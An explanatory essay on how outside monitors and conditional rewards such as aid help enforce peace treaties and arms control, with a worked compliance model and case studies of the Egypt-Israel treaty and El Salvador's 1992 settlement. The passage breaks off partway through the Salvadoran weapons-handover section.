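# Third-party monitoring and conditional incentives in enforcing international agreements

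## Why agreements need monitors, and what a conditional reward adds

In third-party monitoring, an outsider to an agreement, usually another state or an international organisation, collects information about what the parties do. A conditional incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on whether they comply. Governments have combined the two in peace settlements, ceasefires and arms control treaties, with rewards such as aid, fuel and relief from sanctions. Some proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence now include similar arrangements.

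Agreements between states, or between a government and the rebels fighting it, need monitors because no court or police force stands above the parties. Firms can enforce a contract in court, but an agreement between these parties lasts only while each would rather keep it than break it. Compliance means doing what the agreement requires for as long as it requires it, which is much harder than signing. Between 1940 and 1992, 62 per cent of negotiations to end civil wars produced a signed bargain, but the combatants never carried out almost half of those bargains.

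### The danger of disarming

Suppose a government and a rebel army would both rather share power than keep fighting. Their agreement requires the rebels to hand in their weapons and send their fighters home. Until the rebels do this, they can respond to any breach by going back to war. Afterwards they cannot, and the government could arrest their leaders and take full control of the state, even if it was sincere when it signed. Because the rebels foresee this, they either refuse to sign or sign and hide some of their weapons, which the government takes as proof of bad faith.

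Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) argues that this is the main reason civil wars so seldom end in compromise. By her count, 55 per cent of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. States that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so a broken treaty leaves the victim roughly where it stood before. Parties to a civil war have to merge into one state with one army and no border between them.

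Walter argues that having the two sides disarm in small, matching steps postpones the dangerous moment without removing it. Every plan for a single national army reaches a point after which a group can no longer defend itself, and its opponent need only wait for that point. Even a plan with a 95 per cent chance of being safe can look unacceptable to the people who would die if it failed. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance at this stage because former enemies staff them.

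An outsider with troops on the ground can protect both groups through the transition. Walter argues that the groups will believe such a guarantee only if the guarantor has its own stake in the outcome, has enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and shows its resolve in advance, such as by stationing soldiers where an attack would hit them. Sudan's Anya Nya rebels put off signing the Addis Ababa agreement of 1972 until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety.

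Walter reports that talks always succeeded where a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed where none did. Her sample is small. Of the 41 civil wars she examined, 17 reached serious negotiations, and eight of those ended in a settlement that she counts as having lasted five years. One of the eight is Lebanon in 1976, where Syria sent 30,000 troops but fighting returned and continued until 1990. She concedes that when a guarantor has a very large force, it is hard to distinguish enforcing a settlement from imposing one.

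Promising to fight is a large commitment, and many outsiders will send only observers and money. This raises the question of how far these can substitute for a military guarantee.

### Iklé's question

An agreement needs observers to detect violations, and violators must lose something, such as a payment that depended on compliance. The debate over a nuclear test ban around 1960 focused almost entirely on detection. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, thought this focus was lopsided. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He raised the point again in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, asking what would follow detection.

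In 1961, Fred Iklé asked what would happen after a violation was detected, and he worked through the possible answers. Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) compared those answers with the record. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also expected the sanctions to fade, because the injured country would have other policies it did not want to jeopardise and because world opinion has a short memory.

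In its military response to a violation, a country can resume whatever it had given up and so restore the position it would have held without the agreement. Iklé thought this would do little to deter cheating, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off than before if it is caught. He summed up the wager as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, the injured side must leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, which means accepting higher defence spending and a more intense arms race itself.

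The later record partly supports him. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with specialised bodies to handle complaints, and governments had far more practice with sanctions. Roberts nonetheless found few examples of restored compliance apart from those that a change of regime had made possible. One exception, recorded in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, is the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, a violation it later corrected. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, takes up Iklé's question, and its four cases are Krasnoyarsk, the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq and North Korea.

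Governments have done better at limiting the damage. In a separate assessment, the American Academy of Arts & Sciences says that American verification and the ability to respond in time helped keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its violations. In Iklé's terms, this is restoration, but Russia continued to violate some of its agreements.

Agreements are hard to enforce partly because states must volunteer to punish a breach, and those it does not threaten are slow to take on that burden. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

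A conditional reward settles part of Iklé's question in advance. The payer can respond to a violation by stopping payment, which takes away something the violator is already receiving and does not require raising an army or assembling a coalition.

### A worked example

A small model makes the logic easier to check. It is an illustration only, and its numbers come from no real agreement.

In each period, say a year, a party chooses whether to comply. The agreement is worth c to it per period, and an outside payer adds a reward r. Cheating brings an extra gain g that period. Monitors detect cheating with probability p. After a detection, the agreement and the reward end, and both sides get 0 from then on. The party values the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1. A patient party has a δ close to 1.

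A party that always complies receives a stream worth V = (c + r)/(1 − δ). A party that cheats once and then returns to compliance gets c + r + g now, and keeps its future stream only if the monitors miss the breach, which has probability 1 − p. Complying is therefore the better choice if

V ≥ c + r + g + δ(1 − p)V.

Since c + r equals (1 − δ)V, this reduces to δpV ≥ g, or

(c + r)δp/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

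The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the gain. If a party expects no net gain from one breach, it also expects none from repeated breaches.

Suppose c = 2, g = 10, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.3. Without a reward, the left side is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 5.4, well short of 10, so the deal fails even though both sides would do better with it. A reward of r = 2 doubles the left side to 10.8, and the deal narrowly holds. Better monitoring could also sustain the deal without a reward, but the chance of detection would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.56. Because the formula multiplies the reward by the chance of detection, even a generous payment produces no compliance without monitoring.

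Whether the payer acts on a detected violation matters as much as whether the monitors detect it. If the payer acts on only half of the detections and lets the whole arrangement continue after the others, the effective chance of punishment is 0.15, and the left side falls back to 5.4, the same as with no reward. If the other party walks out after every detection but the payer keeps paying after half of them, the left side is 8.1, which is still too low.

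A reward deters cheating only while some of it is still to be paid. A reward of 2 per period is worth 20 at the start when δ is 0.9, but if the payer hands over the 20 at the signing, the party has it whether it complies or cheats. The sum then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the expected loss from cheating is 5.4 again. A payment in advance can persuade a party to sign, or buy the equipment it needs to carry out the terms, but it gives the payer no leverage over what the party does in the fifth year. Outsiders could freeze aid to El Salvador, and could threaten to reverse Iran's sanctions relief, only because part of the reward was still to come.

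American politicians had a similar argument over New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which the United States and Russia extended for five years without conditions in 2021. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on good-faith talks about weapons outside the treaty. Senator Mitch McConnell complained that President Biden had given the extension away for nothing. He had a fair point about leverage over those talks, but he overlooked that the extension also kept limits on Russian forces in place.

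The same formula can include penalties. If detection also brings a loss of k per period, on top of the end of the deal, the left side becomes (c + r + k)δp/(1 − δ), so a penalty of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 2. In these terms, Iklé's complaint about mere restoration is that it sets k at zero. A threat that works need never be carried out, however, while a reward that works must be provided every year for as long as the deal lasts. The effects of rewards and penalties add up in the model, but it is less clear whether they do in practice. NIPP (2018) includes among its questions about past violations whether inducements and penalties together achieved more than either alone.

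### When the monitors get it wrong

So far the monitors have only missed things. They may also accuse an innocent party. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in any period in which the party complies. Compliance is then worth less, because even an honest party will lose the deal sooner or later: V falls to (c + r)/(1 − δ + δf). The advantage of honesty also shrinks, from p to p − f. The condition becomes

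(c + r)δ(p − f) ≥ g(1 − δ + δf).

With a reward of 2 and f = 0.05, or one false alarm in every twenty years of compliance, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 1.45, so the deal fails. At these numbers, the deal fails if the false alarm rate is above about 0.6 per cent a year. For it to hold at 5 per cent, the payer would have to raise the reward from 2 to about 4.5.

Faulty sensors are only one source of f. A payer may also stop for its own reasons, as the United States did when it restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, and to the recipient this looks much the same as a sensor error. A recipient that expects the payer to stop has less reason to comply today.

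Doubtful evidence also does harm by making the payer more cautious. Roberts recounts the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to build support for the charge, and many US allies concluded that they could not trust Washington's handling of evidence. A payer that worries about false alarms will ask for stronger proof before it acts. This lowers f, but it also lowers p, because some real violations will no longer meet the standard.

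### What inspectors take home

Rivals often refuse to open their bases and factories to monitors, even though doing so would raise p and lower f.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer that an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that may respond with sanctions, a counter-build-up or war. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and if it does not, the other side detects it with probability τ. Either event exposes the cheating, so the chance of losing the benefits of the deal is λ + τ(1 − λ). This reasoning resembles the worked example above, but here opening up to inspection raises τ and may also change what each side can expect from a war, in the inspector's favor.

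An agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. If no level of openness meets both requirements, no agreement is possible, however much the two sides would save. The savings would be large. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending in 2016 at 2.2 per cent of its output.

Their evidence comes from three arms races that make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide by then but believed the United States would use the access to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections could never reassure the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its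 military weakness, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each navy's spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could observe from outside.

Other scholars blame domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because neither government will accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems right for the cases they chose, though it is hard to show that the hawks would have supported a treaty with better inspections.

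The Iraqi case also shows the limits of a neutral inspector. The inspectors worked for international bodies, but Baghdad still worried about who would receive their findings. A third party eases the problem only if the inspected state trusts it to keep secrets.

Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) discusses possible remedies. The cleanest is to rely on what a state can observe without consent. Satellites photograph military bases whether or not a treaty exists, so a treaty that uses the photographs exposes nothing new. The sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and the atmosphere for radioactive traces, works in a similar way. Cheaper and sharper sensors should widen the range of what states can agree to limit.

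When inspectors must enter a site, the solution is to limit what they can learn in a way the inspected side can check. One tool is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures an object and withholds the sensitive part of the result. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which in this setting is a procedure for confirming that two objects, such as nuclear warheads, are the same without revealing their physical characteristics.

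These methods have limits. To prove that a device collects only what the treaty allows, its owner may have to disclose how the device works. Sometimes the information needed to prove compliance is itself secret. A treaty that bans a weapon from military bases has to list the bases, and an enemy could use that list to choose targets. Vaynman concludes, fairly pessimistically, that some new tools will make verification more effective but agreements less likely, because states will fear what else the tools could reveal.

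### A payer who cannot bear to stop

Even perfect evidence of a violation is useless if the payer won't withhold the reward. Economists know one form of this problem as the Samaritan's dilemma, which James Buchanan described in 1975. A donor gives aid because it cares about the people who receive it. If their government breaks its promises, the donor is supposed to cut the aid, but the cut would hurt those people. The government knows this and expects the money to continue, so it has less reason to keep its promises. In the worked example, such a donor acts on at most half of the detected violations, and its reward has no effect on the government's behavior.

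The problem affects some payers more than others. Donors' other interests feature prominently in the research on the politics of aid that Joseph Wright and Matthew Winters reviewed in 2010. A government that pays to keep an ally, a base or a trade route has reasons to keep paying whatever the monitors report. When those reasons disappear, as they did for many Western donors with the end of the Cold War, a threat to cut aid becomes easier to believe.

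The kind of reward also matters. Food aid is painful to withdraw, and everyone knows it. Military equipment, advanced technology and summit invitations are easier to withhold because the loss falls mainly on the people who decide whether to comply. This suggests choosing a reward partly for how easily the donor could stop it, though donors don't normally think about aid this way.

### Easy treaties

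Most of this machinery may be unnecessary. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative skill, and the time it takes to change a country's practices. On this view, often called the management view, sanctions are costly, rare and mostly irrelevant, and the useful tools are openness, procedures for settling disputes, and technical and financial help.

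George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the enforcement side's answer in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that this was because most treaties asked states to do little more than they would have done anyway. In the model, if the gain from cheating were 5 instead of 10, the deal would hold with no reward, since the expected loss from cheating is already 5.4. A researcher who studied many such treaties would find excellent compliance and hardly any punishment, and might infer that punishment does not matter. That inference would fail for a treaty that demanded more, because the gain from breaking it would be larger.

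Neither view covers every violation. Roberts concluded from the arms control record that some states sign agreements intending to cheat, and he treated securing compliance from willing states and from unwilling ones as separate tasks. If a party has failed to destroy its weapons because it cannot afford the incinerators, cutting its aid makes matters worse, and it needs money in advance. If it has the incinerators and is hiding the weapons, more money in advance rewards it for hiding them. Monitors who report only that weapons remain do not tell the payer which case it faces.

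The cases that help decide between the two views are those in which a party had to give up land, weapons or an army it wanted to keep. Counting treaties cannot settle the question as long as most of them are easy to comply with.

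## Egypt and Israel since 1979: a monitoring force and yearly aid

Egypt and Israel went to war repeatedly between 1948 and 1973, but have not fought since signing a peace treaty on 26 March 1979. Israel agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured in 1967. Egypt agreed to recognise Israel and to keep most of its army well back from the border. This created a commitment problem, because once Israel had left Sinai, Egypt could break its promise by driving tanks east, and Israel could recover the land only by invading. The two governments dealt with this by limiting the forces in and around Sinai and asking outsiders to check that both sides kept to the limits. The United States also gave large amounts of aid to both.

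### Four zones

Annex I of the treaty divides the area into four zones, running roughly north to south, and limits the forces in each.

| Zone | Where | What the annex allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, from the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised division: up to 22,000 troops, 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces and 480 armoured personnel carriers |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions with light weapons and wheeled vehicles: up to 4,000 troops |
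| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and the monitoring force |
| D | A narrow strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions: up to 4,000 troops and 180 armoured personnel carriers, with no tanks or artillery |

Egypt gave up much more than Israel did, since the limits on its side cover the whole Sinai peninsula. It also may not base combat aircraft anywhere there. An Egyptian army heading for Israel would have to cross a wide stretch of open desert it is not allowed to enter, which would give Israel time to mobilise. In the terms of the worked example, the zones lower the gain from cheating even without a monitor or payer.

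### A force outside the UN

The treaty called for United Nations troops and observers, but few people expected the Security Council to provide them. On the day of the signing, President Carter promised both leaders in writing that the United States would organise a substitute if the UN did not. The existing UN force's mandate in Sinai expired that July, and according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Multinational Force and Observers (MFO)*, the Soviet Union refused to agree to a new one. An American team, the Sinai Field Mission, took over some of the checks. *Origins*, the MFO's account of its own founding, dates the end of the UN option to 18 May 1981, when the Council's president announced that it could not provide the troops.

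Egypt and Israel then created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) by a protocol signed on 3 August 1981, and it started work on 25 April 1982. Under the treaty, the UN force could leave only if both parties agreed or the Security Council approved, with all five permanent members voting in favour. The protocol, which the MFO publishes, replaced that rule with the treaty's amendment procedure, which requires the consent of both countries, so neither can remove the monitors on its own. This mattered to Israel because Egypt had told an earlier UN force to leave Sinai in May 1967, and war followed within weeks.

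The force may have up to 2,000 infantry, who run checkpoints, patrols and observation posts in Zone C and along its edges. A separate group of civilian observers covers all four zones. According to the MFO's *News & Media*, they travel with liaison officers from the host country, mostly in all-terrain vehicles and sometimes by helicopter. The protocol requires a check at least twice a month and an extra one within 48 hours if either government asks. The observers carried out their 1,000th mission in February 2024, an average of about two a month since 1982.

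The MFO's commander must report to both governments simultaneously within 24 hours after the force makes a check or confirms a violation. The government responsible then has 48 hours to correct the violation and notify the MFO. The commander also sends a monthly summary. Egyptian and Israeli liaison officers meet at least once a month, and within 24 hours if either side or the commander requests a special meeting. The protocol sets no penalty for a government that fails to correct a violation.

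The United States is also not on the list of those who receive the reports, although it pays for the aid that is supposed to depend on compliance. American officials do meet both governments in Rome every year to review the force's record. The public learns very little, because MFO staff may not disclose what they find, even after they leave. *Were MFO reports of Egyptian Treaty Violations Kept Secret?* (Lerner, 2025) asks whether the monitors had been reporting Egyptian breaches privately for years, which nobody outside the three governments and the force could have checked. But the secrecy also lets a government pull back a few vehicles without appearing to give in.

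Egypt, Israel and the United States fund the force equally. The MFO's *Independent auditor's report* shows $24 million from each in the year to September 2025. It also shows another $10 million from the United States for protecting the force and about $2.4 million from smaller donors. Egypt and Israel each help pay for inspections of their own troops, so neither can easily dismiss the MFO as a foreign imposition.

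### What American aid depends on

The United States spends about forty times as much on military aid to Egypt as on the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). Congress provided Egypt with $1.5 billion for 2026, including $1.375 billion in military grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026). The military grant had been $1.3 billion a year for decades, and Egypt must spend it on American weapons and services. The Washington Institute's *The U.S.-Egypt Military* puts the total over four decades at just over $50 billion.

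Israel receives more aid than Egypt. The House committee's plan for 2026 gave Israel $3.3 billion in military grants, according to FMEP's *FY26 House NSRP (bill formerly known as SFOPS)*. The United States also signed a memorandum with Israel on the day of the treaty, promising to consult it about violations, consider helping it respond, and try to meet its future requests for aid, subject to congressional approval. But aid to Israel has many other motives, and the treaty condition in American spending law applies to Egypt.

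That condition requires the Secretary of State to certify that Egypt is sustaining its strategic relationship with the United States and meeting its obligations under the 1979 treaty. Under the law for 2014, according to an analysis carried by Middle East Transparent, the administration needed this certification to release the first half of the year's money. To release the rest, it also had to certify steps back towards elected government, beginning with a constitutional referendum.

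The human-rights conditions hold back only part of the military grant, and the Secretary of State can usually waive them. For 2026, Congress withheld $320 million until the Secretary makes several findings on human rights, but allowed a waiver for counterterrorism, border security, nonproliferation or any other important national security interest. For the 2020 to 2023 budgets, the Biden administration and Congress withheld or redirected $750 million, or about 14 per cent of the usual grant. This was a real loss to Egypt, but too small to threaten the relationship. According to *Egypt* (Sharp 2024), an earlier edition of the congressional report, Secretary of State Antony Blinken waived the requirement on $225 million in September 2024 and released another $95 million because he judged that Egypt was making progress in freeing political prisoners.

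The United States showed how it ranked these aims in its response to Egypt's 2013 military takeover. In July the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohammed Morsi, and weeks later the security forces killed at least 1,150 people protesting against the takeover. American law cuts off most aid after a military coup, so State Department lawyers declined to say whether one had taken place, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2022). That October, the Obama administration held back F-16 fighters, tank kits, Harpoon missiles and some cash, but continued to fund counterterrorism, border security and operations in Sinai. Congress wrote an exemption for such security programmes into the spending law of January 2014, and every annual spending law since then has included it, according to Sharp's *Egypt* (2022). Obama released the weapons in March 2015, although the general who had led the takeover,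 Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, was by then president.

So Washington was willing to delay weapons meant for a conventional war, even though this strained relations with Cairo somewhat, but not to withhold the aid most closely connected with the border. Egypt's generals could reasonably conclude that keeping the treaty protected them from the full penalty for what they did at home. The episode is much weaker evidence of what would happen if Egypt broke the treaty, because Washington has never stopped the aid for that reason.

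### Changing the limits by consent

The limits in the table no longer describe the forces in Sinai. Article IV of the treaty lets either side request a review of the arrangements, which the two can change by agreement. When Israel left Gaza in 2005, they agreed that Egypt could post border guards along its side of the Gaza frontier, in the part of Sinai where the annex allows only police. The MFO checks the guards' numbers, weapons and positions. Its *Our mission* lists revisions to the terms in 2007, 2018 and 2021.

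A much larger change followed the insurgency that began in Sinai around 2011. The most lethal group, an affiliate of Islamic State, bombed a Russian airliner in 2015, killing 224 people, and its gunmen killed at least 305 at a mosque in 2017. It also fired occasional rockets into Israel. Lightly armed police could not defeat it, and Israel let Egypt bring in much heavier forces. According to the Middle East Institute, the weapons Egypt deployed with Israel's agreement exceeded the limits the MFO was there to monitor.

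Egypt often sent the forces before asking for Israel's approval. Sources quoted in JNS's *Cairo ups Sinai military presence in violation of peace treaty* acknowledge that Israeli prime ministers approved the new deployments only once they had become routine. Ruth Wasserman Lande, a former Israeli deputy ambassador in Cairo, complained that Israel got nothing in return. Her complaint overlooks Egypt's fight against a group that also attacked Israelis, but it is stronger now that the insurgency has died down.

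Consent to exceptions let the treaty survive a threat its drafters had not foreseen. It also made later disputes harder to settle, because monitors can only compare what they see with what the parties agreed. Yagil Henkin, an Israeli military analyst, says that Egyptian forces stayed after they were no longer needed. If he is right, the exceptions lacked an effective expiry date that would have required Egypt to ask for consent again.

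### The dispute since 2025

The quarrel became public in early 2025. In January, Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yehiel Leiter, told American Jewish leaders that Egypt had built bases in Sinai fit only for offensive operations, which he called "a clear violation". According to JNS's *Israel challenges Egypt on secret Sinai military buildup*, Israel then protested formally, and Egypt proposed American mediation and faster talks between the two governments. The evidence was less clear than Leiter suggested. One source familiar with Israeli checks said there were violations but that the situation was better than in the past.

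In September 2025 Axios reported that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had asked the Trump administration to pressure Egypt. World Israel News' *Sisi insists Egypt wants peace, while Netanyahu fears military buildup means war* (2026) summarises the charges that Egypt had lengthened runways for fighter jets and dug underground sites that might hold missiles. Israeli intelligence had no evidence of missiles inside. An Israeli official said the MFO was flying fewer surveillance missions, which made checking harder. Egypt denied the charges and called its deployments defensive.

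Israel seized the Gaza side of the Rafah crossing in 2024, and Egypt also complains that the troops Israel stationed along the frontier breach the treaty.

Both governments still work with the monitors. Egypt's foreign minister praised the MFO's role that September, and both countries sent delegations to its annual meeting in Rome in January 2026, where the MFO (2026) reported "advanced verification work in key areas". The dispute now also covers things the treaty does not limit. Ayoub (2026), in *The iron tracks of Sinai*, wants Israel to watch a 500-kilometre railway across the peninsula that could carry soldiers as well as freight. On 15 October 2026, Sisi insisted that Egypt would never threaten Israel and said that Netanyahu had once asked him why Egypt was buying weapons.

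The United States has not adjusted its payments in response to the accusations. Since October 2023 the State Department has notified Congress of $12 billion in arms sales to Egypt, including a $4.67 billion air-defence system in July 2025, months after Israel's protest. Because the reward for keeping the peace is largely weapons, it adds to the military strength that worries Israel.

### Aid, monitors or self-interest

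Egypt has not moved towards war even though the yearly grant of $1.3 billion buys far less than it did in the 1980s, which suggests that the aid is not what holds the peace together. Egypt also kept the treaty when the United States withheld weapons in 2013, but that was a weak test because the money for Sinai continued and Egypt wanted Israel's permission to fight there. Still, paying the aid yearly gives the United States something to withhold, and the money goes to the army, which has dominated Egyptian politics for most of the period since 1979. Morsi, whose Muslim Brotherhood had long opposed the treaty, left it in place during his year in office, but either the army's interest in the aid or the cost of a war could explain that.

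Israel has satellites and could detect an armoured division without the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). The force adds a shared account of smaller breaches and a routine way to discuss them, which may stop a misunderstanding from growing. It could not stop a government that had decided to fight.

Self-interest best explains why the treaty has lasted. Egypt recovered Sinai, and Israel no longer had to plan for war with the largest Arab state. Ziada argues in *Sinai* that a shared understanding of threats also connects the two countries. Israel's consent to extra Egyptian troops supports her argument, since neither the aid nor the monitors required it. Egypt also buys Israeli gas, and since 2004 its factories have been able to export goods with at least 10.5 per cent Israeli content to the United States duty-free. But American help was part of that self-interest from the start. According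 to the Center for Israel Education, President Anwar Sadat pursued peace as part of a turn from Moscow to Washington, from which he hoped to gain economic and military assistance.

Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan allow a rough comparison. UN observers have monitored the Golan Heights since 1974, and the line stayed mostly quiet until Syria's civil war, although Syria received no aid comparable to Egypt's. Jordan made peace with Israel in 1994 and receives American aid, but has no equivalent of the MFO. Neither monitoring nor aid seems indispensable to avoiding war, though Israel's military superiority may explain the calm in both places.

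The MFO's commander has been required to report to both governments every month since 1982, so there should be more than 500 reports. These could show whether violations became more common, or corrections slower, when the United States withheld weapons or the observers flew less. A long interruption of aid for reasons unrelated to Egypt would better isolate the effect of the aid. The global freeze on foreign aid in 2025 could have provided one, but President Trump exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel.

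## El Salvador, Mozambique and Angola: aid tied to civil-war settlements

American officials withheld aid from El Salvador twice in 1993 because its government was not keeping the agreement that had ended its civil war, whereas Washington has never stopped Egypt's aid over a breach of its treaty with Israel. No foreign army guaranteed the Salvadoran agreement, but the UN sent observers and the government wanted American money. The case therefore tests whether observers and money can replace the military guarantee that Walter thought necessary. Angola signed a comparable agreement in 1991 and Mozambique in 1992. Angola was at war again within weeks of its election, while Mozambique had about twenty years without war.

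### Elections as occasions to check and pay

All three agreements allowed the rebels to stand for election as a political party. In her book *Electing Peace*, Matanock calls such clauses electoral participation provisions. She found none in peace agreements signed between 1975 and 1988, but almost half of those signed from 1989 to 2005 had them.

Her argument starts from the commitment problem that rebels face when they disarm. Outsiders could threaten to withhold money to deter the government from exploiting its advantage, but they first have to notice a breach and agree that it matters. If an army is slow to reform, they have no obvious date on which to act. An election gives them several, because officials have to register voters, accept candidates, open the polls and publish a count on a known timetable. Both sides are also vulnerable during a campaign, when a party that loses its funding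 or good name may lose votes as well. In the terms of the worked example, elections raise the chance of detection and, because they recur, keep part of the reward in the future.

The elections need not be very democratic for this to work. Matanock notes that many agreements fix part of the result in advance, for instance with ethnic quotas, so that each side gets roughly the share of power it expected. Several other scholars have found that post-war elections on the whole do not help peace. She replies that they group together very different elections, including ones like Afghanistan's in 2009, which the government held in the middle of a war without the rebels. This answers most of them well, but some of her critics argue that elections with former combatants on the ballot are the dangerous ones, because a loser who still has an army may use it again.

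### What ONUSAL verified

El Salvador's government and the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), a coalition of five left-wing guerrilla groups, signed their final agreement on 16 January 1992 after twelve years of war. The FMLN agreed to disarm and become a political party. The government agreed to shrink the army and remove its worst officers, replace the old security forces with a new civilian police force, and provide land for former fighters.

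The UN Observer Mission in El Salvador (ONUSAL) opened in July 1991, after both sides asked it to start monitoring human rights before the ceasefire. According to the United Nations, about 30 human rights observers and lawyers investigated individual complaints and followed them up with the authorities. After the agreement, the Security Council authorised 380 military observers, who watched both armies in their assigned locations, checked their lists of troops and weapons, and accompanied them when they moved. It also authorised 631 police observers, though the mission never had that many. The police observers accompanied the old police and helped train and assess the new force. An electoral team of 36 professional staff joined in September 1993.

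The two sides also enforced the timetable against each other. On 30 September 1992, the FMLN told the UN that it would stop demobilising until it had new dates for the land transfers, which were behind schedule. The government then suspended its army cuts. Two senior UN officials negotiated a new end date of 15 December, which both sides met, at least formally. Linking each side's steps to the other's kept either from getting far ahead, but it also meant that a delay by one stopped both.

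### Two freezes of American aid

The first freeze concerned the army. A commission set up under the agreement had recommended a purge of 103 officers, including the defence minister, General René Emilio Ponce. President Alfredo Cristiani let eight of them keep their posts and merely transferred seven others. In January 1993 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, declared that this did not comply. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1994* (1994) records that the State Department quietly suspended $11 million in military aid in February. The last officers left around the start of July, and the department released the money in September.

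Here the UN judged compliance, the United States controlled the aid, and the army that was resisting bore the loss. The effect of the suspension is hard to isolate, because in March a separate UN-sponsored Truth Commission named Ponce as the man who had ordered the murder of six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter in 1989. He offered his resignation days before the report came out. The aid suspension probably helped, but $11 million was a small sum for an army that had received American support on a vast scale for a decade.

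The second freeze concerned voter registration. Salvadorans needed a card to vote in the elections of March 1994, and in 1993 some 786,000 people, or 27 per cent of potential voters, did not have one. Applicants had to produce a birth certificate or identity document, fill in forms, and come back another day for the card. The Los Angeles Times' *Hopeful Voters Face Hurdles in El Salvador* (1993) describes a student who had already gone back twice for his card and was queuing again. Cristiani's party, the Nationalist Republican Alliance (ARENA), dominated the Supreme Electoral Tribunal, which ran the registration. Most of the people without cards were rebel supporters, who had boycotted earlier elections.

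Opposition parties accused the tribunal of obstruction. Cristiani called the accusation a "smoke screen" for the defeat they expected, and some of the facts supported him. The guerrillas had destroyed dozens of town halls along with their records, and Envío, a magazine of the Central American University, reported that nearly half of the unregistered had no birth certificate. But it also reported a complaint that none of the 22 municipalities in the department of La Libertad, most of them with ARENA mayors, had sent the tribunal an updated list of certificates.

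In *Electing Peace*, a talk on her book, Matanock (2018) says that UN observers went to every municipality to investigate the complaints, found them valid and told their partners. In her account, the United States then froze $70 million in development aid, and members of Congress said openly that slow registration was the reason. The dates fit this sequence only loosely. The chairman of a House subcommittee froze the money in August 1993, a month before ONUSAL set up its electoral division. Other ONUSAL staff may have made the early checks, and a UN technical team had visited in April, but much of the systematic observation came after the freeze and showed whether the government was responding.

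Registration did speed up. Until October, the tribunal had registered 60,000 voters in its best month. By March 1994, 2.3 million people, or 85 per cent of those eligible, had cards, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reagan and Bush Policies are Paying off in El Salvador*, which cites ONUSAL. The share without cards had thus fallen from roughly 27 to 15 per cent, although the two figures come from different estimates of the electorate. The Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database, reports that more than 74,000 applicants were still waiting four days before the vote because their documents were insufficient.

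The freeze does not fully explain the progress, since the registration deadline was approaching and ONUSAL was helping with the work. Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis, in *UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation*, note that the mission took over some of the tribunal's tasks, including compiling the documents for registration. The tribunal seems to have been both unwilling and unable to do the work, and a threat alone would not have produced birth certificates for people whose town hall had burned down. The enforcement and management views of compliance therefore each explain part of its conduct.

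In a later dispute, the UN relied mainly on offering assistance. The government wanted to move polling stations from FMLN strongholds to the departmental capital, which would have forced rebel supporters to travel half a day to vote. The UN and the United States objected, and the UN offered extra transport and security so that the government could no longer cite the danger of violence. According to Matanock, the government then kept the stations running.

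### The depot under the repair shop

The FMLN had handed over about 70 per cent of its weapons when ONUSAL certified the handover as complete on 15 December 1992.

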